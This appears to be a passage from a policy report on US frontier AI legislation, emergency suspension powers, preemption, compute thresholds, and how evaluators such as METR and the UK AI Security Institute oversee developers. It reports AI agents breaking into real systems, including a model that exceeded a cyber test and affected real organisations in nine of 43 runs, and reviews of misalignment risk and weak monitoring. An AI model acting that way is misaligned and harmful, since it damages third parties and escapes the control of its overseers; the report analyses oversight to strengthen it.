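Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, hoped the committee would vote on it in September and add rules on containing models.

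#### Testing

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the three. As introduced, it sorts developers into tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, hire a yearly auditor, and report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
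| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The yearly auditor would check whether a company follows its own plan. The licensed verifier would judge whether the plan itself is good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This goes beyond SB 53, which allows a company to write a weak plan and follow it.

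The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also treats any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, so it would close California's gap. But the Commerce Department could only raise the computation threshold. As developers learn to get more from the same amount of computation, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

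The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want "an outside set of eyes", as one of them, the Republican Celeste Maloy, puts it. They have an outline but no bill text yet, so it is too early to compare the checks in detail. The narrower AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the means to shut a model down, which is useful only if somebody has noticed that the model is dangerous.

#### Emergency powers and judicial review

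Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding.

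The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. The secretary would have to state in advance what the company must do to get the order lifted, and Congress would receive a copy. A company that defied an order would risk a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The maximum for a single violation lasting 90 days would be $900 million. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that would be 4.5 per cent of turnover, compared with the AI Act's maximum of 3 per cent.

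This is a great improvement on the June letter, but the trigger is too loose. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. Read literally, these definitions cover a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away. The bill also sets no minimum probability.

An invented example shows why probability matters. Suppose that suspending a model costs its developer and customers $20 million a day, or $900 million over the 45 days of a provisional order. If the order removes a 10 per cent chance of $1 billion in damage, it prevents an expected loss of only $100 million, which is less than the suspension costs. If the potential damage is $100 billion at the same probability, the expected loss is $10 billion and the suspension is worth it. The bill directs the licensed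 verifiers to consider both the probability and the size of a harm, and it should direct the secretary to do the same.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give its emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Sara Jacobs, a Democratic sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, describes that act's power as one to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her wording is closer to what an emergency power needs, if the bill keeps it. The outline also includes a promise of due process for developers.

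#### Preemption

The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act differ most clearly on how much states may regulate. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risks, and its summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. The SAFE AI Act would set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones.

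Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the bill's preemption of state laws and its lack of any channel for whistleblowers to report violations. Adding a whistleblower channel would be easy. The bill has a better case for preemption than most, because it would replace the state laws with tougher rules. A violation would cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce the federal rules themselves. By comparison, TensorFeed criticised the June draft for replacing California's penalty with plans checked against voluntary standards.

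Preemption would cause harm later, by preventing states from acting when Congress does not. California wrote its law while Congress was debating, and in November it was already considering stricter standards. If the FRONTIER Act passed and Congress then neglected it for ten years, no state could update the rules itself. An expiry date for the preemption clause would reduce this risk, because Congress would have to update the law or give the states their power back.

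#### After the midterms

None of these proposals was law by early December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, which probably improves the chances of a law that leaves states free to go further. But a bill will usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto it, so some Republicans will have to agree. They may demand preemption in return, as they did in the negotiations over privacy.

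Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's leaked draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible, since the Commerce Department can currently stop one with a letter.

### Was the government right to act in June?

The case for the June order is that a model that can find and exploit software flaws may do damage within days, while a new law takes at least months. If researchers had really shown that people could get past the safeguards, waiting for Congress would have been reckless. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that summer also make the fear of such models seem more reasonable.

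The main objection to the order is that nobody outside the government can check whether the danger justified it. The Commerce Department did not publish the evidence, say what Anthropic had to fix, or explain why the department was satisfied on 1 July. Anthropic may have repaired a serious flaw in 19 days, the flaw may never have been serious, or the department may have given way to complaints from customers and allies. The public record fits all three explanations, which would justify very different opinions of the order.

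The dispute with the Pentagon makes this secrecy harder to accept. A court later found that the administration had retaliated against the same company for its speech. There is no public evidence that the June order was also retaliation, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one developer. But if the government had given good reasons for the order, it could point to them to answer the suspicion of retaliation.

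The executive was therefore probably right to have an emergency power but wrong to use it this way. Acting quickly did not require the department to keep its reasons secret once the models were offline. It could have acted on the Friday and published a summary of its findings, without the technical details, the following week.

### A law that is both fast and accountable

A good statute would still let the government suspend a model within hours, but make the suspension harder to sustain over time. An official could suspend a model immediately by stating in writing what it can do, who could be harmed and how soon. Within a week, independent testers with security clearance would try to reproduce the danger. Within two weeks, a judge would decide whether the evidence met the legal standard, and the suspension would end unless the judge extended it. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days are too long for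 a first order based on preliminary evidence. Ball's example of a delay that could cost a developer much of a model's value was slightly shorter, at six weeks.

Congress would also have to stop officials from avoiding these rules. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the only federal means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still claim another reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country. The law could require the same hearing whenever a federal order causes Americans to lose access to a model, whatever reason the government gives. It could also make agencies publish, after a short delay, every request to postpone a release, because an informal request, such as a telephone call, would otherwise remain the easiest way to stop a model.

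Real emergencies will be rare, so the government would have to test the system before one happened. The Bureau of AI points out that nobody knows whether a shutdown procedure works until someone has tried it. A yearly exercise could measure how long an official takes to reach the right person at each developer, and how long the developer then takes to cut off access, including for its own staff. Examiners could also plant a model with a known dangerous ability among several harmless ones and see whether the government's testers identify it.

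After a real order, the most useful evidence would be whether the independent testers confirmed the danger and whether officials treated another company's model with the same abilities the same way. If courts upheld every order, that would not prove much, because judges often defer to the government on national security. It would be more convincing if the government occasionally lost a case, restored the model the same day, and still acted quickly the next time.

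## Can regulators see inside frontier developers and keep pace with them?

Regulators and independent evaluators can now see a good deal of what happens inside frontier developers, but mostly on the developers' terms, and they are not keeping pace. In 2026 an outside team needed eleven weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up research at one company. The company then withheld most of the best evidence from the public.

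Personal data is easier to regulate than frontier AI because many violations are visible from outside the company and data practices change more slowly than AI models. A dangerous model can also harm people in countries where its developer sells nothing.

### Who may look inside

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests frontier models before and after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work within the Commerce Department. Both depend on agreements with developers for access. The EU's AI Office can demand access by law, but has only about 40 people working on safety. The best-known independent evaluator is METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. It works with the British institute and gives the AI Office technical help.

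| Evaluator | What it can examine | Terms | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Agreement with the developer | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models before and after release | Voluntary agreements | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under an earlier name |
| METR, at Anthropic since October 2026 | Internal tools, documents and staff | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can redact some details | Six people |

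In 2025 the US centre used such testing to find two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day. This counts against the claim that regulators learn only what developers choose to tell them.

The British institute's access can go deeper than any customer's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, so a government laboratory can evidently lose control of a model too. The institute reported this publicly in August and no longer allows internet access by default.

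Testing a model also does not always show how capable it is. Before Mythos 5 came out, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR needed harder tasks, which take time to build. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

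### What METR could confirm at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI automating research and found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of other evidence, including its own tests.

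In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether models pursuing goals of their own could do catastrophic harm. The three reviewers, who worked for METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models were not capable enough to be very dangerous. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

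The three reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also made them think its monitoring was weaker than readers of that report would believe. The main reason for reassurance will disappear as models improve.

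METR had much better access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its access between 12 August and 29 October included benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

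Anthropic's public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but the private version added that it might plausibly be more. Readers of the public report alone could not know that the company was less sure than it sounded. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

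Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since a safety report that helped rivals speed up would defeat its purpose. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so evaluators have no agreed standard to audit against. Other scientists need the evidence to develop one and to judge whether the evaluators are any good.

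A government could partly resolve this conflict by giving the unredacted evidence to a second team with the same duty of secrecy. If both teams reached the same conclusion, the public would have to take less on trust.

Outside scrutiny also helps a company find problems it has missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases of its models breaking into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff noticed them only while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

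### Laws take years and models take months

The European Parliament voted for duties on developers of general-purpose models in June 2023, and the Commission could first punish a developer of such models in August 2026, 38 months later. Counting from April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, gives 63 months, but this somewhat exaggerates the delay because the original proposal was not about such models.

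Progress in AI seems to have accelerated during that time. One measure is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published its own record in November 2026, and METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. At the new rate, loss would fall as much in 38 months as it would in 22 years at the old rate.

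Nobody knows whether that rate will last, and loss falling seven times faster does not make models dangerous seven times sooner. METR, using different measures, estimated a speedup of about two times for Anthropic. Even at the lower figure, a regulator that took three years to write a rule would face models that would have taken six years to produce at the old pace.

Legislators can cope better with changing AI models if they write broad duties and leave the tests to technical bodies. A duty to assess serious risks still makes sense when models change, but a numerical threshold in the statute may become outdated.

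### Which models do compute thresholds miss?

The AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ training operations, while California and New York use 10²⁶. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates had typically been too high.

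backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the total includes later training as well as pretraining, and that many of the models used "considerably less". A reply guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶, while several versions of Opus, its next most capable line, did not.

Engineers' usual rule of thumb, six times parameters times tokens, makes it possible to estimate a model's computation when its developer publishes both numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so for V3, an open-weight model of 2024 that used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

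6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

| Model | Training operations | Above the EU threshold? | Above the California and New York threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Invented model A | 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Invented model B | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Many of the 2026 Claude models probably resemble model A, so they would be covered by European law but fall below the state thresholds. But "considerably less" than 10²⁶ could mean half that or a twentieth, and a model at a twentieth would also fall below the EU's threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model if it recognized that the model was dangerous.

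California's law has a less obvious gap. A company that trains one model above the threshold becomes a frontier developer and must have a safety plan, but it must publish a report before release only for models that are themselves above the threshold. If the guesses about Mythos and Fable are right, the law covers Anthropic but does not require such a report for some of its most capable products. Anthropic publishes reports on them anyway, but a less careful company might not.

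The problem grows as developers learn to do more with the same computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate:

operations needed after *t* years = operations needed now ÷ 6ᵗ

An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The number of operations needed would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months.

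Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If legislators want to cover the most advanced models of the day, they should raise it as companies train bigger ones. If they fear a fixed danger, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, they should lower it, because training a model with that ability takes less compute over time. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold in either direction, but a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

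Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on loss. Companies would agree not to pass a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss captures gains in efficiency, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought loss was "directionally much better than just compute". However, Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. A developer could stay within a limit on loss and still make a model much more capable.

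Direct tests of ability would be better in principle, but METR's trouble with Mythos 5 suggests that a test can fail to find the limit of a model's ability. A sensible law would use several triggers, including computation, research spending and test results, and put a model in the stricter tier if it met any of them. Developers would complain about uncertainty, with some justification, but they could get a quick ruling from the regulator before training, much as companies ask tax authorities how a rule applies to them.

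### Internal models, open weights and Chinese developers

A company can gain most of the benefit of a model without selling it. Anthropic's most capable model in July 2026, called Model 2 in its *Risk Report* (2026), was used only by its own staff. A country that relies on controlling access to its market has little power over such a model. The state where the developer has its offices and computers has much more power, because it can inspect them and punish the company whether or not the company sells anything.

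California already uses some of this power through SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the state relies on the companies' own accounts. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the science is changing, but a regulator can enforce only what a company has committed to or what a law requires.

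Governments have the most control over an open-weight model before the developer publishes it. They can require the developer to test the model, and perhaps to delay or withhold it, though American courts might treat the weights as speech. After publication, governments can still punish people who misuse the model and pressure the websites that host it, but they cannot recall copies from people's computers.

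Italy's experience with DeepSeek shows the difference between restricting an app and restricting a model. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the chatbot disappeared from Italian app stores. That protected people who would have typed secrets into the app. Anyone in Italy could still download the model and run it without sending data to China. This didn't undermine the privacy protection, but it meant the order would not have helped if the model itself had been dangerous.

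A Chinese developer that wants European or American customers has to follow local law, as TikTok does, but one that gives its model away may not care much about losing those markets. Export controls on chips may slow Chinese developers down, but neither these controls nor local law gives Western regulators access to their offices. The Chinese government has that access, so rules for the most dangerous Chinese models depend mainly on Beijing.

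### Registration and private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed that developers register their large models with the government and confidentially disclose how they trained the models and what the models can do. Nobody could offer an unregistered model. Registration would help with the knowledge gap, since a government cannot inspect a model it doesn't know about. If companies had to register models when training began, officials would also learn about models that companies had not released.

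Deciding which models developers should register is difficult, but the threshold could be low because registering a model costs much less than auditing it. A government could ask for a short form for any model trained with at least 10²⁴ operations and save expensive tests for models that looked worrying. This system would still miss developers abroad that ignored the law.

Hadfield also wants governments to license private regulators, an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the required result, such as a maximum level of risk, and each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed company, which would design the tests. The government would supervise these companies and withdraw the licence of any that failed. This would help with speed and expertise, because private regulators could revise their tests in weeks and pay engineers more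 than a government can. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would be a cautious version of this system.

But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies, paid by the banks whose products they rated, gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield's answer is for the government to judge private regulators by their results. That works for frequent problems, such as fraud, but much less well for catastrophes. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the government tolerated one disaster per thousand years of a developer's operation. With ten developers, it would expect one disaster a century, which is too long to wait to find out which regulators were incompetent. The government would have to check their work directly, for example by having a second team repeat some of their tests. It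 could also assign regulators to developers at random, so that developers could not choose a lenient one.

OpenAI suggested a more cooperative federal plan in its March 2025 proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Developers would voluntarily share access and findings with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. This would help the government learn about developers' work, and federal security agencies have classified expertise that no state can match. But a reckless developer could decline to take part. OpenAI could reply that a voluntary scheme can start immediately, whereas Congress has spent years failing to pass a law. That is a good reason to start with a voluntary scheme, but not to displace state laws before anyone knows whether it works.

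### Waiting periods and resident evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei called on every frontier developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the kind of access an employee has. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. METR can publish its findings and say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks.

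Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks that comparing METR to a bank supervisor is badly misleading. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR has few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR also shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, though its willingness to criticise Anthropic's reports suggests that these social ties have not made it timid.

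Funding for evaluators raises a similar problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. A law could require all large developers to pay into a common fund, let a public body choose the evaluators, and make it an offence to obstruct them. That would answer most of Gyges's objections. Evaluators who spend years in a developer's offices may still start to think like its staff, but rotating them every year or two would help.

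In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposed that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to examine the model before it accelerated further research. METR had 78 days of access for its study of Anthropic and published a week later, so 60 days would have been too short for a study like that and 90 days barely long enough. But METR was examining a whole company's research, and evaluators already on site might assess one model faster.

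If a company builds a new model every six months and can do nothing useful during a 90-day wait, the wait makes each cycle 50% longer. Companies that don't wait, including foreign ones, gain ground. Amodei proposes requiring the wait by law for all frontier developers and giving the government power to block risky training. The law would stop American companies from gaining on each other by skipping the wait, but a wait that China did not match would be hard to sustain politically.

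Somebody would also have to check that a company was really waiting. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that developers log who ran each job on their chips, for how long and for what purpose, and let auditors check the log. In their example, a company that slows down cuts the share of computation spent on making models more capable from 66 to 20 per cent. They concede that a basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That seems accurate enough to detect a cut as large as the one in their example, but perhaps not to catch a company that slightly exceeded its limit.

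### International agreement

Of these remedies, only an international agreement would cover Chinese developers as well as American ones. Some of the groundwork exists. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei are among the contributors to a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) treat loss of control over highly autonomous systems as a serious possibility, and want countries to produce comparable safety tests, verify one another's commitments and share incident reports. But they leave out military uses, on which governments will find it hardest to agree.

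Most countries could not yet carry out such a plan. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

Verification is the main weakness. Governments can count large data centres fairly easily, so many proposals would monitor only those. backslashN argues that Kaplan's disclosure weakens this approach, because dangerous models may soon need so little computation that they could be trained in unmonitored centres. The best reply is that the most advanced models at any given moment still tend to need a lot of computation, which Kaplan himself calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An agreement on large data centres could therefore delay dangerous abilities without preventing their spread. A two-year delay would still be valuable if governments used it to repair vulnerable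 software and prepare for biological attacks.

Two governments could begin by separately testing the same open-weight model, exchanging the results and working out the reasons for any differences. This would be easier to verify than a slowdown. Without having to reveal secrets, each government would learn whether it could trust the other's tests.

### What would show that oversight is keeping pace

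The most direct measure of whether regulators are keeping pace is the time between the day a developer's staff start using a model and the day outsiders finish assessing it. METR already treats the date when most Anthropic employees got access to a model as important. Suppose staff get a model on 1 March, evaluators finish on 20 May, and the model starts helping to build its successor on 1 June. The evaluators have then finished 12 days before that work begins. If they finish in July instead, the model will already have done part of the work they were meant to consider. Every developer could give regulators these dates, and regulators could publish the gap without revealing anything about the model.

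A timely assessment is useful only if it is accurate. Before a model's release, evaluators should record what they think it can and cannot do, then compare this with what users achieve with it over the next six months. If users keep finding dangerous abilities that the evaluators had ruled out, the tests are falling behind. Researchers should also count how many serious incidents outsiders or routine monitoring catch early, and how many are discovered by accident months later, as Anthropic's fourth break-in was.

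A developer would also have to act on an unwelcome finding. The best evidence would be a case where evaluators found a danger that the company had missed or played down, the company fixed it or held the model back, and a second team confirmed the result. If this happened only at companies that invited evaluators in, regulators would still know very little about the others.
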